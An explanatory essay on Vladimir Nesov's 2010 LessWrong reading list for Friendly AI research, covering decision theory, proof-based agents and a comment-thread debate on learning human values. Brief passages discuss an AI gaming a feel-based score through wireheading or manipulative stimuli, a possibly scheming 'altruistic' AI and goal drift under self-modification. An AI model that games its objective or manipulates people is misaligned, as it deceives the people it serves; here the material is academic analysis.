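# Vladimir Nesov's 2010 reading list for Friendly AI research

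## What the list contained

*Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* is an annotated reading list that Vladimir Nesov posted on the forum LessWrong on 9 October 2010. It has a score of 35 points in a stored copy of the site. Nesov presented the texts as "(potentially) useful training" for making progress on Friendly AI, decision theory and metaethics. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it knows and values, and metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The short list contains some introductory reading, a set of works on decision theory, and ten mathematics textbooks.

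### Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Friendly AI (FAI) meant a very capable AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity. The capital F distinguished this technical sense from ordinary friendliness. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* dates to 2001, described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need.

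In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year as Nesov's list, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) defined Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations "that are reliably stable under self-improvement". They expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code, perhaps through a million changes in a row, none of which could be allowed to go catastrophically wrong. Nobody can guarantee that an agent will achieve its goals, because that also depends on the world. It may be easier to guarantee which goals the agent pursues, because its code runs on a chip that behaves almost perfectly predictably. Their example was Deep Blue, the computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Inspecting its program could not show that it would win, but might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones.

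On their account, the task is therefore to pick, out of an enormous space of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than to add a conscience module that restrains a machine that wants something else. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Most goals should survive self-modification for the same reason, provided that the AI can correctly foresee what a change to itself will do. That condition is demanding, which gives decision theory a place in the programme. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed decision theories designed to stay stable under self-modification among the research worth starting at once.

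The paper also discusses what an AI should value. It argues that human values are very complicated and that people cannot identify them by introspection, so an AI might have to learn them by observing people, asking questions or scanning brains. A fixed copy of present values would not be enough, since an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper raises the idea of an AI that does what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knew.

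The paper came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research organisation most closely associated with Friendly AI. MIRI (2013) announced that the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, after Singularity University acquired its annual conference and the two organisations wanted to avoid being confused with each other. In 2010 the institute was small but had a wide range of activities, including conferences and a visiting fellows programme. An account that Open Philanthropy (2011) keeps on file groups decision theory and "friendliness theory" together as one broad category of the institute's work.

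LessWrong was separate from the institute but involved many of the same people. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute, had founded it in February 2009 as a community blog about reasoning and decision-making, and much of its early technical discussion was about how an ideal agent would make decisions. Nesov worked on decision theory and contributed to the blog regularly. He wrote three of the thirteen forum posts on the list.

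### The introductions and the works on decision theory

For an introduction to the problem, Nesov sent readers to Yudkowsky's "sequences", the long series of essays on rationality from which LessWrong grew, and to the blog in general. He included the essays to explain why anyone would want to work on Friendly AI and to counter the many mistakes people make when they first think about it.

The shorter alternative was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky's chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) opens by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. One source of this false confidence is the habit of imagining any intelligence as roughly human, when human minds are only a tiny fraction of the minds that are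 possible. Another is misunderstanding what makes prediction possible. Although no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will compute, engineers can build a chip that reliably multiplies because they choose a design they understand. Yudkowsky worried that researchers could cause disaster by accumulating working algorithms without understanding how the whole system operates, and believing without good reason that the result will be friendly.

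Later in the chapter he distinguishes two kinds of failure. A programmer might build in the wrong goal, such as a favourite political system, and so treat a means as an end. Or the programmer might intend the right goal but write code that does something else. Nesov's reading list mostly prepares readers to avoid the first kind, on the view that someone has to define the goal before anyone can usefully ask how to implement it.

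The second part of the list starts with *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher's book on subjects from physics to ethics. Nesov thought its approach to decision theory was closer to what Friendly AI needed than the usual treatments in philosophy or game theory. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited the book as their example of work on decision theories meant to be stable under self-modification. Next comes Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, which Nesov described as a more technical treatment "from the same cluster of ideas". It was then a draft dated September 2010, so new that one commenter had not heard of it.

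The thirteen posts come next. One, Yudkowsky's essay "A Priori", is about how reasoning without observation can be justified. The other twelve fall into three groups.

Four of them present puzzles. In "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality", a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Taking both seems to gain the player an extra $1,000, since the boxes are already filled, yet players who take both leave with only $1,000. "The True Prisoner's Dilemma" is about two players who each do better by betraying the other, though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both betrayed. "Counterfactual Mugging", one of Nesov's own posts, asks whether someone who has lost a coin toss should pay a predictor that would have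 given them a large reward for winning, but only if they would pay after losing. In "The Absent-Minded Driver", a driver has to choose at a junction without being able to tell whether he has already passed an identical one. In all four, the agent's way of deciding seems to matter beyond the situation the agent is currently in.

The next four posts are about finding a theory that handles such cases correctly. Yudkowsky's "Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory" and "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve" describe one candidate and the problems it leaves unsolved. Anna Salamon's post on Judea Pearl discusses how to construct the set of alternatives an agent compares. Pearl's mathematics of causation provides a way to work out what would follow from an intervention. Wei Dai's "Towards a New Decision Theory" proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent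 chooses the best overall policy and does not revise that choice after observing evidence.

The last four were at most a few months old when Nesov compiled the list. One of them, Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), gives their history. Yudkowsky had suggested that a decision could affect the world at more points than the agent's actual location, which left open how to find those points. In Dai's scheme, the agent inferred them itself, but through a "mathematical intuition module" that was left unspecified. Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, then wrote an explicit algorithm that makes the inference by logical proof in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma ("AI cooperation in practice"), and described its general properties in "What a reduction of 'could' could look like". Nesov named the resulting approach ambient decision theory (ADT). The final post, "Notion of Preference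 in Ambient Control", dates from 7 October 2010, two days before the reading list, and discusses what such an agent should value.

Read in order, the posts progress from puzzles anyone can follow to constructions that assume some familiarity with formal proof. The third part of the list was meant to give newcomers that background, without which they would get stuck at the end.

### The ten mathematics books

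Nesov introduced the mathematics section as one way to start "from a rusty technical background". He did not give a level for any book or annotate the books individually. The titles and his remarks in the comments suggest the following.

| | Book | Subject | Level | Prepares the reader for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawvere and Schanuel, *Conceptual Mathematics* (1991) | Category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them | Elementary, in Nesov's word | Books 6 and 8 |
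| 2 | Mendelson, *Introduction to Topology* (1962) | Topology, the study of continuity and shape | Introductory | Book 7 |
| 3 | Halmos, *Naive Set Theory* (1960) | Set theory, presented informally | Introductory | Books 4 and 9 |
| 4 | Enderton, *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* (2001) | Formal languages, proof and truth | Introductory | Book 10; perhaps enough for ADT |
| 5 | Mac Lane and Birkhoff, *Algebra* (1999) | Abstract algebra | Intermediate | Books 6 and 8, by supplying examples |
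| 6 | Lawvere and Rosebrugh, *Sets for Mathematics* (2003) | Set theory from the standpoint of category theory | Intermediate | Book 8 |
| 7 | Munkres, *Topology* (2000) | General and algebraic topology | Intermediate | Book 8, by supplying examples |
| 8 | Awodey, *Category Theory* (2006) | Category theory in general form | Advanced | Graduate-level mathematics |
| 9 | Kunen, *Set Theory* (1999) | Proofs that the standard axioms cannot settle certain questions | Advanced | Research-level set theory |
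| 10 | Hinman, *Fundamentals of Mathematical Logic* (2005) | Mathematical logic at length | Advanced | Further work in logic |

The list includes a gentle book early on and a harder one later for each of category theory, topology, set theory and logic. Only algebra has a single book. Five of the ten books are about sets or logic, which fits Nesov's remark that logic was the part of mathematics that mattered most for thinking precisely about Friendly AI.

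The order of the list was not obvious to every reader. One commenter asked for a suggested sequence and recommended learning algebra and topology before category theory, so that a student would already know some of the objects that category theory generalises. Nesov answered that the books were already in order and that he had "essentially followed this rule". Awodey's general treatment of category theory comes after Munkres on topology and Mac Lane and Birkhoff on algebra. *Conceptual Mathematics* could open the list, although it is about categories, because it is elementary. Another reader asked for the books to be sorted by dependency and difficulty.

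Nesov also explained only in the comments where the sequence was supposed to end. He wrote that much more mathematics becomes accessible at graduate level, so the first step is to get there. The ten books were a way to do that by self-study while learning the basic tools of logic, though he called it "probably not the best way". His own background had been rusty about a year earlier.

A commenter who hoped to contribute to Friendly AI, through research or by earning money to donate, asked whether getting through all the mathematics would be a sign that they were suited to the work. Nesov replied that he could not say whether "this truckload of textbooks" would produce any results. He planned to keep reading textbooks until he found something better, because he knew how to do that but did not know how to make progress on Friendly AI. In November 2011 he added a note saying he no longer endorsed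 the mathematics list's scope or some of its entries.

### Suggested additions and missing subjects

Commenters soon proposed more. One asked whether any theoretical computer science would be useful and pointed to the Curry–Howard correspondence, the discovery that systems of formal proof and certain models of computation have the same structure. The correspondence treats a proof as a kind of program, so it was a natural suggestion for a list that led up to agents acting on proofs. Another commenter recommended *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a reference work on the main ideas of the subject, for its breadth and good writing. Someone else suggested Nick Bostrom's website and the book *Moral Machines*.

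Nesov replied that an improvement should help a self-taught reader reach graduate level. He said that "more math books" were not an improvement just because they were related to what was already on the list, and that anyone with another goal in mind should state it first. The commenter accepted this and said that the post could easily have made the aim clearer. The commenter also thought two paths might help, one for readers below graduate level and one for those already at it.

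The list has no textbook devoted to probability, statistics, machine learning or artificial intelligence. One commenter objected at length that it cited no existing AI research. The absence of probability is more surprising given where the list appeared, since the sequences rely heavily on Bayesian inference, the rule for revising degrees of belief in light of evidence. A reader who followed Nesov's recommendations would meet that idea in essays but get no systematic course in it.

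Other guides on the same forum set different prerequisites. Slepnev wrote *Math prerequisites for understanding LW stuff* (2010) for a reader who had asked for the minimum needed to join the forum's discussions of decision theory. He gave four tests and no required books. The reader should be able to find the equilibria of simple two-player games, solve the Monty Hall problem and its variants, write a program that prints its own source code, and solve aiming puzzle at the end of Yudkowsky's cartoon guide to Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Slepnev estimated that this would take a few days for someone who had studied mathematics before and a few weeks for someone who had not. A commenter doubted that a beginner could learn the logic in a few weeks, but Slepnev stood by his estimate, arguing that the hard part is learning to think rigorously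 at all.

Slepnev meant his tests for readers who needed to follow an argument in the forum, while Nesov chose books for someone who would try to extend the theory. Even so, Nesov's list has no textbook on probability or games, which are two of Slepnev's four requirements. A longer list, updated on 8 October 2010 in the comments under Slepnev's post, did include machine learning texts, but only as a useful extra.

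*References & Resources for LessWrong* (2010), a much larger catalogue, appeared the day after Nesov's post and linked to it, either from the start or after one of its many revisions. By May 2011 it included basic arithmetic videos and material on neuroscience, the board game Go and science fiction. It listed *Good and Real* and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory paper, as Nesov's list did, and also the *Princeton Companion*. Its long section on probability described Bayes' theorem as essential for understanding the reasoning behind most writing on the site.

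## Why Nesov thought Friendly AI needed mathematics

In the comments under *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, Nesov called the definition of Friendly AI's goal the main mystery, which is why he left AI techniques off the list. He thought efficient implementation came later and depended on that definition, since there was no point in learning to solve efficiently "the problem you don't want to be solved".

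A commenter under Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that proposed UDT, had divided the problem the same way. An engineer can type a building plan and the laws of mechanics into a program, which then works out how the building will behave. A powerful AI with an arbitrary goal is like that program with a random plan, because it will solve a problem nobody needed solved. The engineer can enter the right plan, but people can't enter their own values, which are too large to write down and which they use without being able to state. A Friendly AI needs to combine the problem statement, which is in human minds, with the power to solve it, which is potentially in computers.

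Nesov used "preference" to mean a formal definition of what an agent values, separate from how the agent pursues it. He wanted a general way to define any agent's preference given its program, one that would also cover human preference. He called this the "impossible problem". A solution might let a procedure derive people's values from the people themselves, so that they wouldn't have to write those values out by hand.

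Nesov's "best guess at productive subgoal" was to develop decision theory further. A preference is what an agent's decisions are meant to serve, so an exact account of preference needs an exact account of what a decision affects and which alternatives the agent compares. Dai's post had given a partial account, describing an agent with preferences about how certain programs run and treating the physical universe as one of those programs. But Dai left open how to translate human preferences faithfully into that form and how the agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics. Nesov thought mathematics was the best preparation because it teaches people to work with precise ideas, and his own agents used logic to make decisions.

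The strongest step of this argument is the first, that an AI that efficiently pursues the wrong goal is no help. It is less clear that anyone can settle the goal before knowing much about how the AI will work, and the step from decision theory to human preference is a guess. When someone in another thread asked Nesov why he seemed confident in the approach, he answered that he wasn't confident it would lead anywhere, but that it was the best one he knew.

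### Controlling a program that has no inputs

*Controlling Constant Programs*, which Nesov posted a month before the list, is a small example of the work he had in mind. It uses Newcomb's problem, in which a closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor foresaw that the player would leave behind a second box containing $1,000.

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, had turned the problem into a short program. In standard Python it is:

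```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program `agent()` is the player. It returns 1 to take the closed box alone and 2 to take both. The world program, `world()`, calls `agent()` twice, first to predict the choice and then to carry it out. If `agent()` returns 1, the closed box holds 1,000,000 and `world()` returns 1,000,000. If `agent()` returns 2, the closed box is empty and `world()` returns 1,000.

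The agent's task is to make `world()` return as high a value as possible. An ordinary control problem has a variable to adjust and a formula for how the result depends on it, but this one has neither. Neither `world()` nor `agent()` takes inputs, so the code of each completely determines its output. If someone pasted the code of `agent()` into `world()` wherever the call appears, no single element of the resulting program would be the agent's control variable.

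Slepnev's agent gets round this by searching for proofs. It has the source code of both programs. It looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns this action, then `world()` returns this amount". When the search ends, it picks the statement with the largest amount and returns the action in it. In Newcomb's problem it can easily prove:

- `agent() == 1 ⇒ world() == 1000000`
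- `agent() == 2 ⇒ world() == 1000`

The agent doesn't need to look at its own code for either proof, because both follow from the code of `world()`. Action 1 gives the larger amount, so the agent takes only the closed box and gets the million.

Nesov called the pair of statements a moral argument for action 1, meaning that an agent that has proved the pair is justified in taking that action. The pair is odd because the agent will return only one of the two numbers. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the statement about the action the agent doesn't take is true whatever value it gives for `world()`. By returning 1, the agent makes the premise of the first statement true, and this determines what `world()` returns.

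In this sense, the agent controls a program's output even though the program's code already determines it. The agent usually can't work out that output in advance, but it can make statements about its own decision true or false as it chooses. By proving what follows from each of these statements, it learns what else its decision would settle.

Nesov's next example shows why the agent should work out these connections for itself. Suppose the predictor runs a different program, `agent2()`, which always gives the same answer as `agent()` but may look nothing like it:

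```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Now `agent()` appears only in the last line. An agent that thought it controlled only that line would treat the contents of the closed box as fixed and notice that returning 2 always adds 1,000, so it would take both boxes and get 1,000. An agent that can prove the two programs give the same answer arrives at the same moral argument as before and gets 1,000,000. In a third version, `world3(action)`, Nesov passed the decision in as an explicit parameter. The problem is the same, but the parameter makes it easy for the agent to overlook the prediction, which matters just as much. He advised plugging in all the parameters, "forgetting about the seams", and recovering every dependence from scratch.

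One commenter asked why the agent couldn't replace each call to itself with a candidate action, run the world program, and keep the best result. Nesov pointed back to `world2()`, where that substitution would leave `agent2()` unchanged. Slepnev conceded that when the calls are easy to find, his method adds little to plain substitution.

Dai had already included such cases, since in his scheme a choice has "logical consequences" for any program whose output is logically tied to the agent's, even if the program never calls the agent. An agent using ambient decision theory finds those consequences by proof. Nesov chose the word "ambient" because such an agent has no fixed location from which it acts. It also has to find out where its decision makes a difference.

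### Proofs from false premises

An agent that reasons from premises it is about to make false could go badly wrong. Slepnev gave a partial reassurance. If the agent could derive a contradiction from "`agent()` returns 2", it could prove anything from that premise, including that action 2 yields more utility than any other action. It would then take action 2, which would make the premise true and arithmetic inconsistent, so this can't happen if arithmetic is consistent.

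That argument rules out a false promise of huge rewards, but a proof that makes a good action look bad can also mislead the agent. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, worked through this danger using the same Newcomb program. Here A is the agent's action and U is the amount `world()` returns. If the agent takes both boxes (A=2), then A=1 is false, so "A=1 ⇒ U=0" is true. If the agent finds that statement first, along with "A=2 ⇒ U=1000", and stops searching, it compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both boxes. That decision makes the misleading statement true, so the agent gets $999,000 less than it would have by taking one box, even though its proofs contain no mistake.

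The agent gets into this trouble most directly by proving that it won't take some action. Once it has proved that A is not 1, it can prove "if A=1, then U is 0", or the same with any other number in place of 0. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gives the example of an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious proof searcher can give this agent a valid proof that leads it to the wrong action. Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that such proofs were a problem for UDT.

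Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent's probability module is 99 percent sure that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5. The agent takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true. So a module can judge accurately which statements are true and still be unsafe to rely on.

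Nesov's repair was to have the agent take any action that it proves it will not take. This sounds perverse, but the point is that the agent should never have to do it. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself and called the step playing "chicken with the universe". The agent in that post has an imaginary device, an oracle, that says at once whether a formal system S can prove a given statement. It follows three steps:

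1. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find an amount that S proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the largest amount.

Slepnev then proved that this agent takes the closed box alone. S proves the two correct statements from the code of the world program. Suppose it also proved a wrong one, such as "A=1 ⇒ U=42". Since S proves "A=1 ⇒ U=1000000", it would also prove that A is not 1. By the first step the agent would then take action 1, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only true things, it never proves any such wrong statement, and the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000.

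No such oracle exists, but Nesov's 2012 post describes a version for an agent with limited time. If the ordinary proofs are at most L steps long, a correct statement and a misleading one about the same action can be combined to prove that the agent won't take that action, in only slightly more than 2L steps. The agent can check every proof up to that length before trusting any such statement. A commenter, endoself, objected that a longer check changes the agent's program and could make the ordinary proofs longer too. Nesov agreed this was possible and said the method needs an L that still holds after the change.

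All of this came after the reading list. In a December 2011 comment, Nesov recalled working out the rule explicitly that April, so in October 2010 he was recommending a theory with a known gap and no explicit repair. The rule also has gaps. *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes an agent that chooses between the options 5 and 10 and always imagines an option before picking it. Someone with scans of its brain might prove that it will imagine only 5, without proving which option it will pick. Assuming that it picks 10 then leads to a contradiction, so anything can be proved about the result of picking 10, and the rule is never triggered. Later work at MIRI, including Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, treated reasoning about logically impossible alternatives as a research problem in its own right.

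### Preference as a set of axioms

In the Newcomb example, the world program both describes the situation and specifies how good the result is. Nesov's "Notion of Preference in Ambient Control" turned this into a general account of what an agent values.

The post starts from a formal theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic or set theory, in which the agent does its reasoning. Nesov added two symbols, A for the agent's actual action and O for the actual outcome, each with axioms that define it. A moral argument is then a statement such as "A=1 ⇒ O=10000". Any set of axioms can define O, which can be a real number, an infinite set or some other mathematical structure, and need not be the output of a program. The agent needs to prove things about O but never needs to calculate it.

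The agent uses outcomes only to rank its options, so Nesov replaced O with U, the actual utility. He then defined preference as the set of axioms that defines U, and the agent as the definition of A. A decision problem consists of these two definitions. They normally don't refer to each other, and the agent must work out how they are connected.

Textbook decision theory starts with a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each option, but in Nesov's account the agent has to discover that function. It looks for a function F for which it can prove that F(A)=U and can also prove the value of F for every possible action. It can't find two such functions that disagree, because if F and G gave different values for some action, taking that action would imply two different utilities. That contradiction would bring back the problem with false premises.

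A definition of this kind can pick out a value without stating it, which is promising for human values because nobody can write them out in full. But the post doesn't specify which axioms would define what a person wants. It gives a form that human preference might take, and the "impossible problem" of deriving those axioms from a person was still unsolved when Nesov published the reading list.

### The mathematics this work uses

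The post on preference draws on the logic part of the list. Readers need to know what a first-order theory is and what it means for a statement to be true in every model of a theory, meaning every structure that satisfies its axioms. The post also uses the completeness theorem for first-order logic, by which every statement true in all models of a theory has a proof, though an agent with limited time will find only some of those proofs.

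To answer a commenter who asked why the agent's real decision must be provable at all, Nesov needed another standard result, that even a very weak theory of arithmetic can represent any computation. For the program `agent()` there is a formula w(x) such that the theory proves w(n) if the program returns n, and proves that w(n) is false if it returns anything else. Nesov defined A by the axiom w(A), so if the agent returns 1, "A=1" is a theorem. A proof of the agent's decision therefore always exists, and the agent has to avoid finding it too early.

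The discussion under the post suggests that readers needed these prerequisites. One reader had read and understood Enderton's logic textbook, which is on the list, and still found the opening unclear. Another worked through the representation argument over many comments, and Nesov ended by advising that reader to reread a good textbook.

The decision theory posts make no comparable use of topology or category theory. In September 2011 a commenter who knew logic well said they had no idea how category theory could bear on what a Friendly AI should value. Nesov replied that the book list was somewhat obsolete, though the list of posts was not. He doubted that ranking the areas of mathematics was useful, beyond some emphasis on foundations. His reason for studying more mathematics than the theory required had always been the general hope of building "mathematical muscle" for larger leaps, though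 he didn't know what those leaps would be.

Nesov thought the studying had helped him. He wrote that about a year before he posted the list, his attempts to think about decision theory were "not quite adequate". Mathematics, he said, let him think more clearly and handle more complicated constructions, and logic led him to the formal versions he was working on in 2010. This is one person's account of his own progress, and it covers only decision theory.

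### What remained unclear

Proof search was never a practical way to make decisions. A commenter told Slepnev that listing every possible proof would be too slow even for the toy version of Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev agreed that it was "all completely impractical". He had only wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself could still consider alternatives. In September 2011, Nesov described a deeper limit. Relying on proofs had made the theory more concrete, but had also made it useless wherever an agent can't expect complete proofs, which is almost everywhere outside "very simple thought experiments".

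By then Nesov thought the central mystery was acausal control, the influence of a decision on things it doesn't physically cause, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem. "But we don't understand that idea," he wrote. His difficulty was that the utility function the agent discovers is only one of many that correctly connect its action to its utility. Some of the others are misleading, and the method works only because the agent fails to find them. He couldn't say what made one function better than another, or whether the idea extended to facts other than actions and utilities. A year earlier he had considered the goal itself the main mystery. He still hoped acausal control might help infer what a Friendly AI should value, but he now proposed a more modest milestone, which was to state the problem clearly enough to give to mathematicians on LessWrong.

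Nesov's 2012 post and its comments contain a tentative answer. Perhaps an agent controls an event when it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given its own decision. The Prisoner's Dilemma fits this description. Two agents can cooperate if each can prove "if I cooperate, the other cooperates", provided that neither proves too early what it will do itself. (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, later built cooperating programs from the logic of provability.)

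The problem is harder when the predictor is weak and the agent is powerful enough to simulate it. The agent can work out what the predictor has done, so it seems bound to take both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor therefore has to expect this and leave the closed box empty, so the agent loses the million because of its extra computing power. Nesov suggested that the agent could refrain from predicting the predictor, using the same trick that stops it from predicting itself. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov replied that he wasn't proposing a complete decision procedure, and that it might be a good idea to treat all sorts of facts this way.

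## The objection that the list ignored AI and human psychology

The longest dispute under *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* began with a commenter who doubted that the references would "contribute significantly to solving AI". None of the references covered existing AI research. The commenter asked whether the mathematics on the list had helped solve any practical problem, for example in computer vision, control, natural language processing or automated theorem proving.

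The critic also complained about LessWrong in general, saying that its members often discussed neat mathematical problems, usually about some form of gambling, but said little about the technical problems of building general AI or the progress made on them. The critic thought a site devoted to rationality should define its problem and measure its progress. Otherwise it risked becoming "merely a mathematical social club, or worse, a probability based religion".

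Nesov gave his usual answer, that the goal has to come before the means. The critic agreed that the goal mattered but wanted a balance, because investigating a problem and trying to solve it inform each other, as in academic research. The critic argued that any AI will need a model of human and social behaviour to make predictions, so working out how an AI could learn one would also be a large step towards Friendly AI. If the system could predict how people would feel in a given state of the world, it could look for the utopia they would be most enthusiastic about. Yudkowsky's essays seemed to be exploring that problem by hand, and the critic found this entertaining but wasn't sure it was progress.

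Some people who worked on Friendly AI shared the view that building things teaches lessons that reflection can't. In a conversation about MIRI's strategy (Open Philanthropy, 2013), one participant wanted to know how many of the designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse than an AI that only makes paperclips. They expected to learn this "from trying to build the systems" rather than from philosophical reflection. The participant was talking about Friendly AI research, not computer vision, so the remark supports the critic's method more than the critic's choice of subjects.

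### Predicting how people would feel

Nesov replied that predicting how a person feels "isn't really helpful to anything". He pointed to two essays, one about wireheads, people who get pleasure by stimulating their brains directly. He thought the other obvious arguments for studying the details of AI also failed on reflection, because "we don't have the slightest technical understanding of what it is we want".

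He was right about the proposal as the critic first stated it. An AI that can predict outcomes still needs a rule for choosing among them. If the rule is to choose whatever feels best, the AI has a reason to put electrodes in everyone's brain. The LessWrong post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* argues against that rule with a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. In this version, scientists could connect people to a machine that gives them maximal pleasure for the rest of a very long life, and anyone who would refuse wants something besides pleasure.

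But Nesov didn't answer the point about method. People can learn from a failed proposal. He said that such arguments always fail on reflection, but this gave the critic no reason to expect the next one to fail.

Another commenter then offered a version that was harder to dismiss. Suppose that someone can build a function feel(x), which predicts how people feel in situation x. The same function can also predict how they would feel on being told about a situation. The two can differ, since a person might enjoy being permanently drugged but be horrified to hear of the plan. The commenter's idea was to score each situation X roughly like this:

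score(X) = feel(someone suggests X, and the listener knows feel(X) and all the alternatives)

Ranking situations by this score might recover something like preference. The commenter's one practical concern was that the simulated listener would have to keep every possible situation in mind without the function returning "worn out" each time. They asked whether anyone saw other problems.

The reply, which appears to be Nesov's, made two suggestions. The first was to work out what would maximise the score. The answer would be "a wireheading stimulus" rather than anything people wanted. Such a stimulus is an input that produces an extreme reaction in the simulated listener, whether or not it describes a good world.

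*Taking the AI's Perspective*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same test to the goal of finding simple explanations for varied observations, which is associated with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. An AI could achieve this goal without people or art by building huge numbers of devices that each produce complicated data from a simple starting number, and then revealing the number. This would work much better than pursuing science and art, even though the goal sounds like a reason to value them.

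The second objection was that a Friendly AI has to evaluate whole possible worlds rather than verbal descriptions of them, and a whole world contains far more data than a person can handle. The commenter accepted this but was less sure about the first objection. They doubted that any description in words could affect them like an electrode, though they allowed that the possibility alone might rule out the method.

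That doubt was reasonable. How far words alone can manipulate a listener is an empirical question, and a designer could limit the AI to short, plain descriptions. The objection about whole worlds is harder to answer, because someone who approves of a world's description has approved only of what the description mentions.

### Whether every solution is a form of wireheading

The critic didn't see how a wireheading solution differed from one that people would want, since any solution satisfies human desires by some process. The critic asked why it should matter if the "wire" is an elaborate social order instead of a cable into the brain.

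One reply was that evolution favours creatures that reproduce over creatures that alter themselves not to care about reproducing, so wireheading is dangerous wherever there is competition for resources or a chance of meeting aliens. The critic accommodated this by proposing an AI that maximises survival as well as wireheading. On this view, wanting to survive is just one more desire to satisfy, so every design for Friendly AI is still a kind of wireheading.

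The evolutionary reply was weak because it addressed which creatures survive, when the question was what people want. A better answer distinguishes getting what one wants from feeling that one has got it. A parent who wants a child to be safe wants more than the feeling that the child is safe. A drug could produce that feeling without making the child any safer. The critic's argument works only if all desires are about the desirer's own state of mind, and the experience machine gives some reason to doubt that.

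This reply doesn't address the critic's broader point. By "feel" they meant more than pleasure, including the feeling that something is correct or proved. They argued that human minds will have to judge whatever the answer turns out to be, and modelling those minds seemed the most efficient way to find it. They suspected that the desire for some other kind of answer was holding back practical work. In their view, an AI could start with goals that few people would dispute, and it only had to improve on what people already had.

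### A million uploaded minds

Nesov responded that the AI will have to choose actions in every problem it faces, including problems no human can understand. He agreed that actual people, with all their psychology, are the only source of sufficiently detailed data about what people want, but he didn't know how to interpret that data.

He asked the critic to imagine having a perfect oracle for mathematical proof and a million uploads (human minds running as software) living in a virtual world of any design. Researchers could run and restart any number of experiments on them, and infer the properties of infinite collections of experiments. Even then, he wrote, "You still won't know how to even approach creating a FAI."

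This is his best argument in the thread, because he grants the critic more psychological data than any science could collect. The oracle can answer any precise question, but "what do these people want?" isn't yet precise. An upload might accept a plan when rested and reject it when tired, or change its mind after hearing the same arguments in a different order. The experiments would record all these answers but would not show which should count.

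His conclusion is too strong, though. Someone with a million minds and unlimited time could at least ask the minds to work on the problem, which is an approach even if it might fail.

The critic answered that any solution will come from discussions that lead a group of people to agree on a course of action, and that a good enough model of psychology could be used to find every such discussion. Each resulting plan would convince everyone, so the critic asked what could make one better than another, unless there was some "transcendent answer" beyond what people find convincing. The question challenged Nesov to say what else he was looking for. It also exposed a gap in the critic's own method, which could find many convincing plans but gave no way to choose between them.

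Nesov hoped to find the abstract reasons behind agents' decisions, such as the decision to accept an argument. He thought that even if most of a person's decisions were mistaken or poorly defined, the reasons behind the better-defined ones might show what to do in the other cases. He was still working on this at the time and did not yet have an answer. He also warned against algorithms that use people as components, because their designers would have to account in advance for ways the system could fail, design decisions they might regret, and questions that no human can understand.

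### An altruistic machine that solves the problem itself

The critic then suggested that researchers could build something like an advanced altruistic human instead of a provably correct machine. This AI would lack many of the motives that evolution gave people, and it would learn better strategies over time, as humanity did when it developed probability theory. As it came to understand human reasoning, it could propose its own solutions to Friendly AI.

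The critic acknowledged that such a system might produce convincing but manipulative solutions, but argued that its output only had to be more trustworthy than a human's. An analysis of its reasoning might show that it had no capacity for scheming, which nobody can show about a person. The critic also asked whether a "robot Vladimir" could solve the problem faster than the human one, and whether there was any reason to think this less safe, given that other people would go on developing AI anyway.

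Nesov said that speed wasn't the only issue, because the system also had to keep its original goal "after quadrillions of incompletely understood self-modifications". He doubted that humanity could keep its own goals in the long run, and he doubted the same of societies of uploads and other schemes with no explicit notion of preference. His argument rebuts the idea that a good start is enough. It doesn't show that human researchers would do better, since their goals drift too, and he didn't answer the question about AI development continuing regardless.

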